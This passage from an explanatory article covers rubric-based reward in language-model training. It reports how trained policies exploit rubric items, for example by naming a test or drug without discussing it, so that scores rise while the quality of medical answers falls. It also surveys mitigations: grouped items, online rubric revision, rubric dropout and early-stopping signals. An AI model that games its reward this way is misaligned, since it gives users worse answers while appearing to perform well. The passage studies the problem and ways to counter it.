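The researchers also showed that a developer can spot the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item, such as a test or a drug, without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the roughly one-point change from rewording an answer without altering its meaning. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the reward, because the rubrics had no criterion against it.

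A language model scored both sets of items, so no physician confirmed that the answers got worse. When two language models compared the answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained medical policy in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. They disagreed in science, where one chose the untrained policy in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. For writing, both chose the trained policy by a wide margin. The problem is therefore well supported in medicine but doesn't affect every use of rubrics.

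Both studies trained fairly small models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the largest current models exploit rubrics as readily.

### Grouping, revising and dropping items

If adding up the items is the problem, a developer can give credit for some of them only as a group. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the items into two to five groups and awards each group's combined weight only if the answer satisfies every item in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its points.

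In the ibuprofen example, the key fact, the warning and the absence of invented sources could form one group with a combined weight of 12, and plain language could form the other, with a weight of 2. X fails both groups and gets 0, while Y gets 2/14, or 0.14. An answer with correct, complete advice in technical language gets 12/14, or 0.86, so plain language can no longer make up for a missing fact.

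The disadvantage is that partial progress earns little reward. If a policy meets each of three grouped items 50% of the time, independently, then raising one item's rate to 60% raises the rate of meeting all three only from 12.5% to 15%. A policy that rarely meets all three would get almost no guidance from the reward.

The method raised the score on the physicians' items from 26.0 to 36.8, recovering 38% of the loss but leaving the policy far below the untrained model's 54.1. It also raised the score on HealthBench's own items to 35.0. Having the grader give one overall score for the original list recovered nearly 40% of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42% made no difference, so length alone did not cause the loss.

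Other researchers revise the rubric during training, because a list written beforehand can't cover every habit a policy will develop. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compare the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy and turn the differences into new rubric items. They report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises both the items and their weights in response to the policy's errors, but keeps the original requirements.

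Such comparisons often change several things at once, but *RARE* (2026), which trains a model to write video scripts, isolates a single revision. The researchers copied the policy at the first rubric revision, then trained one copy with the old rubric and the other with the new one on the same data. The copy trained with the new rubric scored 0.12 points higher after five steps and 0.79 higher after 20. The result covers only three types of video and 20 steps, so it doesn't show whether the advantage lasts or whether the policy later learns to exploit the new items too.

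*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random set of rubric items at every step, so that the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. This makes it harder for the policy to specialize in a few easy items, but it can't add a missing item or correct a grader bias that affects every item. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins, and could be used alongside the other approaches.

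A developer can also stop training before exploitation becomes dominant. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference between the likelihoods with and without the rubric shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. This measure followed the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them, while GPT-4o-mini's scores did not indicate that training should stop. However, the measure only tracks progress towards meeting the rubric, so it can't detect qualities that the rubric leaves out.

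### Where the disagreement goes

Rubrics remove some disagreement. Two annotators who disagree about whether a warning matters more than plain language may still agree on whether an answer contains the warning. A developer can also read a rubric's items and change one without collecting new labels.

But physicians still disagree about more than a fifth of HealthBench verdicts, even though someone else has already chosen the items. The choice of weights also decides questions on which annotators would have differed. Suppose five experts would set the penalty for an invented source at -1, -2, -3, -4 and -5. X wins at -1 and -2, the two tie at -3, and Y wins at -4 and -5. If the developer adopts -4, a consistent grader will always prefer Y, and no agreement statistic will show that the experts were evenly split.

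That split would have appeared in the labels from ordinary comparisons, but a rubric doesn't record it unless the developer asks several experts to write items and weights for the same prompt independently. The developer could then score the same answers with each expert's rubric and see how often the highest-scoring answer changes. On prompts where it changes often, the experts' reasons for their weights would show whether one had overlooked a danger or they wanted different answers.
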